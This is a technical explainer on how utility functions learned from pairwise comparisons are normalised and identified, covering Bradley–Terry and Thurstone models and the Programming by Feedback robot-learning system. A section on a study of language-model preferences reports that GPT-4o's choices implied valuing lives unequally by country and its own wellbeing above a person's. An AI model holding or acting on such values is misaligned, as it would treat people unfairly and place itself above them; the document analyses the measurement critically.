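# Normalisation and identifiability of utility functions learned from pairwise comparisons

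## What pairwise comparisons say about a utility function

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that infers what people want from their choices. In its most common form, a person repeatedly picks the better of two items. A program then gives each item a number, called its utility, so that preferred items get higher numbers. Statisticians have rated chess players and sports teams in much this way since the 1920s. Engineers now use the method to give robots and language models goals that nobody manages to write down by hand.

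Many different sets of utilities fit the same choices, even with unlimited data. Learning methods therefore add a convention, such as requiring the utilities to average zero or the weight vector behind them to have length one. Some conventions only select one of several equivalent ways to write the same preferences, while others assume something about the person that no choice supports. The two kinds look similar when written down.

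Take a commuter with three ways to work, each lasting three ten-minute steps. Going by bus means waiting, riding, riding. Going on foot means walking throughout. Going by train means walking, waiting, riding. Each of these records is a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions (a fuller record would also list actions such as boarding). Suppose the commuter values ten minutes of riding at 2, of walking at 1 and of waiting at −1. These numbers for single steps form a *reward function*, and their sum over a trajectory is its *return*. Many learners make later steps count for less, by multiplying the second step's reward by a *discount factor* γ, the third's by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9 the returns are:

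- bus: −1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.42
- walk: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71
- train: 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 1.72

Without the discount, bus and walk would tie at 3, so the choice of γ alone settles which of them comes out ahead.

The same returns can be computed from a *feature vector*, a list of numbers that describes the trajectory. For the bus, the discounted times spent waiting, riding and walking are (1, 1.71, 0), and weights of −1, 2 and 1 give a return of 2.42. A *utility function* assigns a number to the whole trajectory, with higher numbers for trajectories the person prefers. The return is a special case. A commuter may also care about the journey as a whole, such as whether it felt rushed, and a utility function can include that without using step rewards. The *margin* between two trajectories is their difference in utility, which is 0.29 for walk over bus and 0.70 for bus over train.

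The learner sees none of these numbers, only which journey the commuter picks.

### Why people compare and do not score

Asking people for scores instead of comparisons seems simpler, since a score out of 100 carries far more information than a choice between two options, and sorting the scores also gives the comparisons. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this argument in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment had 100 participants, who were randomly assigned either to score items one by one or to compare them in pairs. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons and counted the mistakes in both groups.

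| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
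| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate in every task. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. The gain in accuracy was large for questions of fact, but only two percentage points for taglines, the task nearest to a matter of taste. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" in those tasks means disagreement between answers.

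A second problem with scores is that people use scales differently. *Perceptual adjustment queries and an inverted measurement paradigm for low-rank metric learning* (2023) points out that even one person's scale can drift over time, which makes raw scores hard to pool. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem but, as the same paper notes, they discard the size of the difference, so scores of 1 and 2, of 9 and 10, and of 1 and 10 all become the same comparison.

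In theory, that loss has a limited effect on accuracy. If people give n scores to d items, with noise of variance σ² in each score, the best achievable average squared error per item is dσ²/n. Shah and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds for n comparisons that also scale as d/n, so comparisons give more accurate estimates whenever their noise is low enough. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) restates the result, which depends heavily on the model's assumption that the learner already knows how noisy the comparisons are.

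For text, the usual argument for comparisons is that an evaluator cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph but can reliably say which of two responses is better, as Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. That may be true, but numerical answers need not take much longer to give. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked people how much they would pay to swap a worse response for a better one, and the participants reported, anecdotally, that each item took only 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

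### Identifiability and equivalence classes

Now suppose the commuter can compare every pair any number of times. Each candidate utility function, together with a model of how choices depend on utility, predicts a complete pattern of answers. Two utility functions that predict the same pattern belong to the same *equivalence class*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) builds its classes of reward functions in the same way, by treating a source of data as a function from rewards to observations and grouping together rewards with the same output.

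A learner with unlimited comparisons can find the right class of utility functions but cannot single out one member of it. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, provided the model of choice is right. It must therefore have the same value for every member of the class. The ranking of the three commutes may be identifiable while the number 2.42 is not. Which quantities are identifiable depends on the kind of choice the learner observes.

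### Error-free choices

Suppose the commuter always picks the journey with the higher utility, and the learner observes that they choose walk over bus and bus over train. The utilities 2.71, 2.42 and 1.72 predict these choices, but so do 3, 2 and 1, or 1000, 2 and 1. Any increasing transformation of a utility function that fits the choices also fits them. The information is *ordinal*, meaning that it determines the order of the utilities but not the distances between them.

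The order of outcomes is not enough to determine which gamble has the higher average utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two gambles. The first gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and the second gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second now looks better.

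Whitfill and Slocum turn the same point into an impossibility theorem about language models. A developer choosing between two models must trade off their responses across many prompts. One model might correct a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while the second model improves spelling and style on two others. The second model wins two comparisons to one, but the comparisons don't record that the medical correction is worth 100 and each of the other improvements 0.2. The theorem states that no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can pick the most preferred available model in every case. It assumes that the comparisons contain no noise, which matters a great deal.

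### Choices between lotteries

*Cardinal* information covers the relative size of the gaps as well as the order. The classic way to get it, due to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, is to offer gambles. Give the commuter the bus for certain, or a lottery that yields the walk with probability p and the train otherwise, and adjust p until the commuter no longer minds which. If the commuter values lotteries by their expected utility, this happens when

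u(bus) = p · u(walk) + (1 − p) · u(train).

With the utilities above, p = 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. The bus sits 71% of the way up from the train to the walk.

Any other utility v that fits the commuter's lottery choices must satisfy the same equation with the same p. Eliminating p from the two equations leaves v = a·u + b, with a = [v(walk) − v(train)]/[u(walk) − u(train)], which is positive because both utilities rank the walk above the train. The argument works for any item and any pair of reference points, so lottery choices determine a utility up to a *positive affine transformation*, which means that its zero and unit can be chosen freely. Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified the use of expected utility by proving that a person's choices must fit some such utility if the person can rank any two lotteries, never ranks them in a circle, keeps any strict preference when the chances change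 by a small enough amount, and does not reverse a preference when the same third lottery is mixed into both sides.

Temperature scales can be chosen with the same freedom, and Gao (2026) uses them as a warning in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*. A day that warms from 1°C to 11°C is 1,000% warmer in Celsius, 53% warmer in Fahrenheit and 3.6% warmer in kelvin. Similarly, "walking is 12% better than the bus" is meaningless, since adding 100 to every utility cuts the figure to 0.3%. Ratios of margins, however, are the same in every utility of the class, so the step from train to bus is about 2.4 times the step from bus to walk in all of them.

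### Noisy choices

People's inconsistency helps a learner infer how much more they value one option than another. Suppose that on each occasion a random disturbance is added to the margin, meaning A's utility minus B's, and the person picks A whenever the total is above zero. The share of choices that go to A is then a function of the margin. Without the disturbance, this function is a step, so margins of 0.29 and 29 both produce 100% and the learner cannot tell them apart. With the disturbance, the share rises gradually with the margin, and each margin produces a different percentage. A learner who knows the function can then recover the margin from the percentage.

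The usual slope is the one in the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(β[u(A) − u(B)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here σ is the logistic function and β, the *inverse temperature*, governs how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 1 the commuter takes the walk over the bus 57.2% of the time, the bus over the train 66.8%, and the walk over the train 72.9%. Solving for the margin gives

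u(A) − u(B) = (1/β) · ln[P/(1 − P)],

which turns those percentages back into 0.29, 0.70 and 0.99. Two utilities u and v that predict the same percentages must therefore agree on every margin, and so v(A) − u(A) is the same number for every item A. All that remains free is one constant added to everything. Skalse and colleagues draw attention to the odd consequence that noisy comparisons are less ambiguous than perfect ones.

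They also stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The margins change if the logistic curve is replaced with the normal curve, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone used. A pair that splits 99 to 1 has 4.2 times the margin of a pair that splits 75 to 25 under the logistic curve, but 3.4 times under the normal. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the percentages unchanged, so a learner who knows the shape of the noise but not β can determine the utilities only up to a choice of unit and zero, just as with lotteries.

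Whitfill and Slocum doubt that choice frequencies measure what a developer cares about. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both pairs split close to 100 to 0, so the Bradley–Terry model gives them about the same margin. The margin tracks how reliably people choose one response over the other, which need not match how much the difference matters to them, and more data would not fix this. They add that real datasets usually hold only one answer for each pair, which is too few to estimate a percentage, so a fitted model has to rely on data from similar pairs.

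Their other piece of evidence is weaker. The payments people named cluster more tightly than they would under a logistic distribution, and they count this against the model. But the logistic distribution in the Bradley–Terry formula describes the noise within one comparison and doesn't restrict how margins spread out over thousands of different pairs.

### When a normalisation is harmless

A *normalisation* is a rule that fixes the zero, the unit or both. Gao calls a normalisation proper if it selects exactly one representative from every equivalence class, and proves that a proper normalisation does not change what can be determined from the data. This suggests testing a normalisation by counting how many members of each equivalence class obey it.

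- If the count is always one, the rule is *harmless*. It only picks a label.
- If some class has no member that obeys, the rule is an *assumption*. It excludes utilities that predict different choices from all those it lets through.
- If some class has several members that obey, the rule is *incomplete*, and equivalent utilities remain in play.

Whether a normalisation rule is harmless, incomplete or an assumption depends on the data as much as on the rule. Suppose the rule gives the worst item utility 0 and the best utility 1, and the person is not indifferent between everything. With lottery choices the rule is harmless, and the commuter's utilities become 0, 0.71 and 1. With error-free choices it is incomplete, because the bus can have any utility between 0 and 1. With Bradley–Terry noise at a known β of 1 it is an assumption, because it implies that the person chooses the best item over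 the worst 73.1% of the time. The commuter's rate is slightly below this, at 72.9%. Someone who chooses the best over the worst 95% of the time has a utility margin of 2.94 between them, and no utility that obeys the rule can predict a rate close to 95%.

Setting the mean utility to zero, by contrast, is harmless when β is known. It fixes the one free additive constant and leaves the differences between utilities unchanged, so Shah and colleagues can impose it without further argument. The commuter's utilities become 0.43, 0.14 and −0.56.

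A rule can also exclude some people's preferences while failing to give others a unique utility function. Again at β = 1, requiring every utility to lie between 0 and 1 excludes the person with the margin of 2.94. The commuter's utilities span 0.99, so they satisfy the rule with the train's utility anywhere from 0 to 0.01.

Gao extends the warning to anything a learner adds after normalising, such as a prior or a smoothness condition, because these can treat members of one class differently or favour one class over another. A penalty on the sum of squared utilities is a typical case. Among utilities that differ by a constant, it selects the one with mean zero, which is harmless, but it also shrinks every margin towards zero and moves every prediction towards 50–50. If the strength of the penalty is fixed, this effect weakens as answers accumulate, whereas the effect of a hard limit on the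 size of the utilities does not.

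## Scoring a fixed list of items with the Bradley–Terry model

The simplest preference learner works with a fixed list of items, such as chess players, universities or hobbies, and gives each item its own number instead of computing it from a feature vector. Statisticians usually call this number a *score*. It is the item's utility in the Bradley–Terry model with β set to 1.

Suppose a person picks A over B 75% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time. Each preference has odds of 3 to 1, which correspond to a margin of ln 3, or about 1.10, so A lies 1.10 above B and 2.20 above C. The model predicts that the person picks A over C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

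This prediction can fail. Three items give three percentages but only two free margins, so if the person picked A over C 80% of the time, no scores would fit all three percentages. Longer lists test the model more strictly because they have many more pairs than free margins. With 20 items, there are 190 pairs and only 19 free margins.

### Choosing the zero

The scores (2.20, 1.10, 0) and (1.10, 0, −1.10) have the same margins, so they fit equally well. There are three common conventions for choosing among such scores.

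| Convention | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item (here C) scores zero | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Scores sum to zero | 1.10 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Strengths sum to one | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The last row lists *strengths*. An item's strength w is e raised to the power of its score, which turns the Bradley–Terry formula into P(A over B) = w(A)/[w(A) + w(B)]. Adding a constant to every score multiplies every strength by the same factor, so the strengths stay in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1 and all three conventions give the same probabilities. The scores that match the last row are −0.37, −1.47 and −2.56. They do not sum to zero, so making the strengths sum to one is a different rule from making the scores sum to zero, as Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) point out in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*.

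Some similar rules don't fix the zero point. One is to require B's score to be the average of A's and C's. The scores above still meet this requirement after any shift, and it also excludes anyone whose gap between A and B differs from their gap between B and C. Wu and colleagues note that requiring a weighted sum of scores to be zero fixes the zero point only if the weights do not add up to zero.

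The choice of convention affects the error bars. In March 2020, 52 members of the statistics department at Carnegie Mellon University made 750 comparisons among 21 online activities to vote on their favourites during the pandemic. A widely used R package sets the score of the first item in the file to zero by default. Here that item was "Virtual Meeting", which appeared in only 8 comparisons. Its score was fixed at zero with no uncertainty, while the other 20 activities got very wide error bars. When Wu and colleagues made the scores sum to zero instead, "Virtual Meeting" got a wide error bar and the others got relatively narrow ones. They prove that this rule gives the smallest total variance, and recommend it.

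Either rule works for anyone who needs only the margins between scores. An error in the score of "Virtual Meeting" shifts all the other scores equally, so subtracting one from another removes it. But comparing error bars by eye can mislead. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) uses Thurstone's normal curve to analyse the choices of 303 Vienna students among six universities for a semester abroad. With Stockholm at zero, St. Gallen scores 0.325 and Milan 0.240, with standard errors of 0.043 and 0.044. If those errors are treated as independent, the gap is 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But both errors include the same uncertainty about Stockholm, and after allowing for that, the gap is 1.98 standard errors.

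None of these zeros marks the point where liking turns into disliking. Cattelan notes that two people can make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other likes none. Telling them apart requires a different kind of question from a pairwise comparison.

### Groups that never meet and items that never lose

All three conventions are sufficient only when one constant is free. Suppose the list also contains D and E, and people compare these two with each other but never with A, B or C. Adding the same constant to the scores of D and E then leaves the prediction for every compared pair unchanged. Two constants are now free, and making all five scores sum to zero fixes only one of them. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that no amount of such data can rank items in one group against items in the other. Setting a separate zero for each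 group would give every item a score, but the difference between A's score and D's would mean nothing. Cattelan gives the example of two beverage studies, which researchers can combine only if at least one drink appears in both. The same problem arises between prompts when people only compare responses to the same prompt.

Estimation can also fail for items that people do compare. Suppose A beats B in all 10 of their comparisons. A margin of 2 gives this record a probability of 28%, a margin of 5 gives it 94%, and a margin of 10 gives it 99.95%. The usual method, *maximum likelihood*, chooses the scores that make the observed answers most probable. Here a larger margin always makes them more probable, so the estimate grows without limit. The same thing happens when a group of items wins every comparison with the rest, even if results within each group are mixed.

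Finite estimates exist, and are unique once a convention fixes the zero, exactly when every split of the items into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other. This condition is named after Ernst Zermelo, who studied the model in 1929, and Lester Ford, who showed in 1957 that it is both necessary and sufficient. An equivalent test is to draw an arrow from every item to each item it has beaten and check that a path of arrows leads from any item to any other.

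If the condition fails, some of the estimates may still be usable. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, sort the pairs by following the arrows:

- If arrows lead from each item to the other, the estimated probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- If they lead only from the first item to the second, the first wins with estimated probability 1.
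- If they lead neither way, every probability fits equally well.

For example, if A has beaten B and C and nobody has compared B with C, the chance that B beats C could be anything, even though A links the two. Butler and Whelan warn that a program that skips this check will converge slowly, if at all, and that missing estimates are the usual reason a program reaches its iteration limit.

More data cures an unbeaten record but not a missing link. If the true scores are finite and the comparisons link the whole list, upsets eventually happen. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) shows that finite estimates exist with probability at least

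1 − n(n − 1) · [κ/(1 + κ)]^L,

where n is the number of items, κ is the ratio of the greatest strength to the smallest, and L is the number of times people compare each linked pair. For A, B and C, κ is 9, and 50 comparisons per pair bring this to about 97%. A person who never errs is an exception, since more answers from them still reveal only an order.

Statisticians often keep the estimates finite by penalising extreme scores, and Cattelan cites two such methods. The penalty then largely determines the size of the estimated margin. If A has won all 10 comparisons, adding half a win to each side gives a margin of ln(10.5/0.5), or 3.04, while adding a tenth of a win to each gives 4.62.

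### When no scores fit

So far we have assumed that the Bradley–Terry model is true. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that when the model is false, fitting it to enough data gives the scores whose predicted percentages are closest on average to the true ones. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data.

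If the model is true, one set of scores matches every pair, so with unlimited data these weights make no difference. If it is false, fitting some pairs more closely means fitting others less closely, and the weights determine which pairs are fitted best. Suppose a person picks A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. When all three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are 0.20, 0 and −0.20, so A ranks first. When A is compared with C ten times as often as either is compared with B, the best-fitting scores are −0.14, 0 and 0.14, so C ranks first. The person's preferences are the same in both cases, and unlimited data would not change either ranking, so the ranking depends on how often the researcher asked about each pair.

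Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on two synthetic sets of percentages that had the same best-fitting scores, only one of which fit the model exactly.

| | 128 comparisons | 131,072 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Error in scores, model true | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Error in scores, model false | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Error in predicted percentages, model true | 6.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Error in predicted percentages, model false | 10.2 points | 6.6 points |

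The scores stabilised about equally well in both cases, so stable scores are no evidence that the model is right. To test the model, a learner has to compare the predicted percentages with the observed ones.

The Bradley–Terry model can fit comparisons perfectly even when its scores only describe how the data were generated. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds whenever the winner and loser of each comparison are drawn independently from two separate sources. An item's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Suppose a developer runs a good text generator and a bad one, and labels everything from the good one as preferred. If a response makes up 60% of the good generator's output and 20% of the bad one's, its score is ln 3, whatever anyone thinks of the response. If the developer instead produces the good response by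 editing the bad one, the two are no longer independent, and Pukdee and colleagues treat such data as a warning sign that the model may be wrong.

The choice of pairs matters even when the model is true, because it affects how fast the estimates improve. The paper's bound on the error in the margins is inversely proportional to a measure of how tightly the comparisons link the items. For a plain list, this measure falls to zero when the list splits into groups with no comparisons between them. If a single rarely compared pair joins two large groups, the list still counts as linked, but only a few answers determine the estimated gap between the groups.

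### Thurstone's model and its free scale

Thurstone's model, from 1927, starts from utilities that fluctuate. On each occasion every item's utility takes a random value from a normal distribution, and the person picks whichever item is higher at that moment. If the fluctuations are independent and equally large for all items, then

P(A over B) = Φ([m(A) − m(B)]/s),

where m is an item's mean utility, s is the standard deviation of the difference between two items, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Doubling all the means and s together changes nothing, so *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) simply sets s to 1. In that unit a 75% preference means a margin of 0.67, and two such margins predict that A beats C 91% of the time, where Bradley–Terry predicts 90%. Telling the two curves apart on this evidence would take thousands of comparisons.

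A more flexible version gives each item its own standard deviation, which can be small for an item that people judge consistently and large for one they waver over:

P(A over B) = Φ([m(A) − m(B)]/√[s(A)² + s(B)²]).

If every mean and every standard deviation is multiplied by the same positive factor c, then c cancels from the fraction and the probabilities stay the same. Adding a constant to every mean also leaves them unchanged, since they depend only on differences between means. We can therefore make the means sum to zero and rescale so that one item's standard deviation is 1 without changing any probability, provided that item's utility varies at all. Setting every standard deviation to 1, however, assumes that all items are equally noisy.

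When each item has its own standard deviation, a short list leaves more than the zero and the unit undetermined. For example, if people choose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% and A over C 91%, standard deviations of 0.71 for all three items fit these percentages with two equal gaps of 0.67. Standard deviations of 0.62 for A, 0.78 for B and 0.91 for C fit them just as well, with gaps of 0.67 between A and B and 0.81 between B and C. Fixing the zero and the unit doesn't settle whether the gaps are equal, because three items still have four unknowns and only three percentages. The percentages outnumber the unknowns once the list has five or more items.

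### Scoring a language model's own choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this flexible version to study the preferences of language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid striking the Earth, and asked 23 models from 2024 or earlier which of two they would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, generally asked each question ten times, and averaged the answers. They began with randomly chosen pairs, then concentrated on pairs of outcomes with similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far.

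Among randomly sampled triples of outcomes, the chance of a circular preference fell below 1% for the largest models, whereas coin flips would make a quarter of triples circular. Fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. When questions allowed a free-form answer, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

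The paper describes the fit but gives no rule for setting the zero or the unit of the utilities. It reports utilities from about −3 to 3, which is roughly the range that 500 values with mean zero and standard deviation one would span. Only some of the findings depend on the choice of zero and unit.

| Finding | Depends on the zero | Depends on the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Few circular preferences | No | No |
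| Free-form answers match the highest utility | No | No |
| Exchange rates between goods | No | No |
| Larger models have more similar utilities, by cosine similarity | Yes | No |
| Larger models have more similar utilities, by standard deviation | Yes | Yes |
| Larger models come closer to expected utility on lotteries | No | Yes |

*Cosine similarity* measures the angle between two lists of numbers. The utilities (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) express opposite preferences and have a similarity of −1. Adding 10 to every number doesn't change the preferences but raises the similarity to 0.99. If each model's utilities average zero, cosine similarity equals the ordinary correlation and this problem doesn't arise. The convergence result depends on the utilities averaging zero, which their range of −3 to 3 suggests but does not prove.

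The lottery test is the paper's best evidence that the spacing of the utilities is meaningful. The fit estimates the gaps between utilities from how often a model's choice between two items varies. Under expected utility, the same gaps should also predict the value of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and the average mismatch was smaller for larger models. However, the mismatch is measured in units of utility, so comparing it across models requires the same unit for all of them.

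Mazeika and colleagues estimated the exchange rates from choices between different quantities of different goods. They fitted a curve U = a · ln(N) + b to the utility of N units of each good, then looked for quantities with equal utility. They reported that GPT-4o's choices implied trading roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan, and valuing its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Changing the unit of utility multiplies every a and b by the same number, and changing the zero adds the same number to every b. Neither affects which quantities have equal utility, so these findings don't depend on the normalisation.

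Exchange rates are sensitive to the slope a. If two goods share a slope, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. A difference of 1.15 gives a rate of 10 to 1 when the slope is 0.5, and 100 to 1 when it is 0.25. A model that mildly favours one country but barely responds to the number of lives will therefore appear to trade lives at extreme rates. If the slopes differ, the rate also changes with the number of lives. The researchers left out goods that fitted the curve badly, but their cutoff, a mean squared error of 0.05, depends on the unit.

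Whitfill and Slocum's objection to reading importance from choice frequencies applies here too, and the problem grows as models become more decisive. Concentrating on close pairs helps, since choices are most likely to split on those. But if Thurstone's model is wrong, it also makes the fitted utilities depend partly on which pairs the procedure selected, for the same reason as in the circular example above.

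Another weakness is the treatment of order. On close pairs, GPT-4o often picked "A" whichever outcome was listed first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often picked "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the format does not allow it. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and they found that the resulting utilities predicted held-out choices markedly better.

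That result justifies averaging the two orders rather than ignoring order, but it does not show that the model is indifferent. Suppose a model prefers one outcome by a Bradley–Terry margin of 1, so that it would pick that outcome 73% of the time if order had no effect, and that coming first adds 5 to an option's score. The model then picks its preferred outcome 99.8% of the time when it comes first and 1.8% of the time when it comes second. The average is 50.8%, which implies a margin of only 0.03. Sports statisticians handle the same problem by estimating home advantage separately, in an extension of Bradley–Terry that Butler and Whelan describe. With enough answers, that method would recover the margin of 1. Ten answers in each order would usually be too few, because the preferred outcome would most likely win all ten when it came first and none when it came second.

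## Unit-norm utilities over discounted feature sums: Programming by Feedback

Giving each item its own score does not help with items that nobody has compared. Robots produce new behaviour, so a learner that trains them from comparisons has to generalise. One way is to describe each behaviour by a feature vector and learn one weight per feature, like the commuter's weights for waiting, riding and walking. The weights give a utility to any behaviour whose features are known.

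*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) describes an early system of this kind in full, including the prior, the model of human error and the rule for choosing questions. The computer demonstrates behaviours and the user only judges which of two is better, without writing a program or a reward function.

### How the system learns

The utility of a behaviour with feature vector y is the weighted sum

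U(y) = ⟨w, y⟩ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_D·y_D,

where w is the list of weights and D is the number of features. In the simplest tasks, each feature is the discounted time that the robot spends in one state, as in the commuter's feature vectors. The discount therefore enters when the computer builds the feature vectors, and the user's answers never revise it.

Each round has four steps:

1. The computer demonstrates a new behaviour.
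2. The user judges whether it is better or worse than the best one so far.
3. The computer updates the probability of every possible w.
4. The computer searches for the next behaviour to demonstrate.

Before the user gives any answers, every w of length one is equally likely. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag call this a uniform prior on the unit sphere in *Interactive Robot Education*, their paper on an earlier version of the system.

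If users never made mistakes, each answer would cut the sphere in half. A preference for y over y′ would let the computer discard every w for which ⟨w, y − y′⟩ is negative. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), a forerunner of Programming by Feedback, worked with the set of weight vectors that remain after all the cuts. Every cut passes through the centre of the sphere, so whether a vector remains depends only on its direction. Requiring length one therefore excludes only a user who is indifferent between everything.

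We can also learn more from error-free answers when utility is built from features than when each item on a fixed list has its own score, where the answers give only an order. Someone who is indifferent between three units of one feature and two of another must have weights in the ratio 2 to 3 for those features. Enough comparisons between varied behaviours determine every such ratio. This extra information comes from the assumption that utility is a weighted sum of these particular features.

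In step 4, the computer looks for the behaviour with the highest score. To score a behaviour, it compares that behaviour's utility with that of the best behaviour so far under each set of weights that remains plausible, takes the higher value, and averages the results. A behaviour scores well if it is probably good or might be much better than the current best.

### What the noise level M means

Real users make mistakes, mostly when two behaviours are about equally good. Programming by Feedback models these mistakes with a threshold δ. If the margin z = ⟨w, y − y′⟩ exceeds δ in absolute value, the user always picks the better behaviour. Otherwise the user picks y with probability (δ + z)/(2δ), which rises linearly from 0 at z = −δ to 1 at z = δ.

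The computer does not know δ, and assumes that it takes a fresh value for each answer, uniformly between 0 and an upper limit M. Akrour and colleagues considered a single fixed δ but rejected it, because one unusually large mistake could then prevent the computer from ever identifying the user's weights. Averaging over δ gives, for margins between −M and M,

P(y over y′) = ½ + (z/2M) · [1 + ln(M/|z|)].

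Beyond M in either direction the better behaviour always wins. The chance of a correct answer is then:

| Margin | M = 0.25 | M = 0.5 | M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 76% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 92% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Only the ratio z/M appears in the formula, so M plays the same role as 1/β in the Bradley–Terry model. The computer fixes M in advance, so requiring weights of length one limits how consistent the model can take a user to be. If the computer estimated M from the answers, the requirement would only set the unit of utility. For example, a user with weights of length one and M = 0.25 answers exactly like a user with weights of length four and M = 1. If the computer fixes M at 1, generally no weight vector of length one matches this user.

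The scale of the features matters in the same way. Akrour and colleagues give an example in which the features of each behaviour sum to one. The largest possible margin is then √2, which occurs when one behaviour spends all its time in a state with weight 0.71 and the other in a state with weight −0.71. With M set to √2/2, users never err when the margin exceeds half of this maximum. If the features are instead discounted times, with γ = 0.95 and 300 steps, they sum to about 20 and the largest margin is about 28. The same M then rules out mistakes on margins above 2.5% of the maximum.

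M also limits the expected loss from the user's mistakes. For one comparison, this loss is the margin times the chance of picking the worse behaviour. It is largest, at about M/20, when the margin is about 0.28M and the user errs 18% of the time. Akrour and colleagues use this bound to justify ignoring mistakes when the computer chooses its next question, but the computer still allows for them when it interprets the answer.

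Later work on robots often uses logistic noise and caps the length of w at one, which leads to a different set of problems.

### The experiments

Akrour and colleagues tested Programming by Feedback on three simulated tasks and on Nao, a 58 cm humanoid robot. They compared two of the results with those of a method that Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli published in 2012.

| Task | Runs averaged | Comparisons needed | Wilson and colleagues |
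|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld with 25 states | 21 | about 30 | – |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 48 | about 2 | about 15 |
| Riding a bicycle | 21 | about 15 | about 20 |
| Nao, 13 states | 5 | 10 | – |
| Nao, 20 states | 5 | 24 | – |

In the gridworld, an agent starts in the centre of a five-by-five grid and has to reach a corner. Half of its moves fail. Akrour and colleagues thought 30 comparisons was rather a lot for such a small problem and attributed this to the features, which record the time spent in each square but not which squares are neighbours, so the computer cannot infer that a square next to a good one is probably good too.

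Cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, had much more informative features. Each of the nine features measures how close the pole stays to a particular combination of angle and speed, summed over time with a discount. The computer soon gave the largest weight to a feature centred near the balanced position. Two comparisons were enough because the features already captured most of the solution.

The results of Programming by Feedback and of Wilson and colleagues are only partly comparable. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) explains that Wilson and colleagues' method learns a probability distribution over controllers by checking whether a controller's behaviour resembles what the user preferred. Their method also shows users short clips, whereas Programming by Feedback shows whole demonstrations, up to 3,000 steps long for the pole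 and 30,000 for the bicycle, so one comparison can take a user much longer. However, Programming by Feedback solved a harder version of the bicycle task, with continuous actions instead of five discrete ones.

Akrour and colleagues call M = 1 the low-noise setting in the bicycle task, although it is the noisiest of the three settings in the gridworld. Both descriptions can be correct if margins in the bicycle task are much larger than 1, so a value of M is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the features.

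Simulated users gave the answers in the gridworld, cart-pole and bicycle tasks. With the earlier system, the researchers also acted as users themselves and taught a small wheeled robot to approach another robot, using 16 states and M = 0.5. In all five runs the robot reached its target after five answers. In one run the user's third answer was a mistake that gave the state "nothing in sight" the highest weight, but the system recovered one round later.

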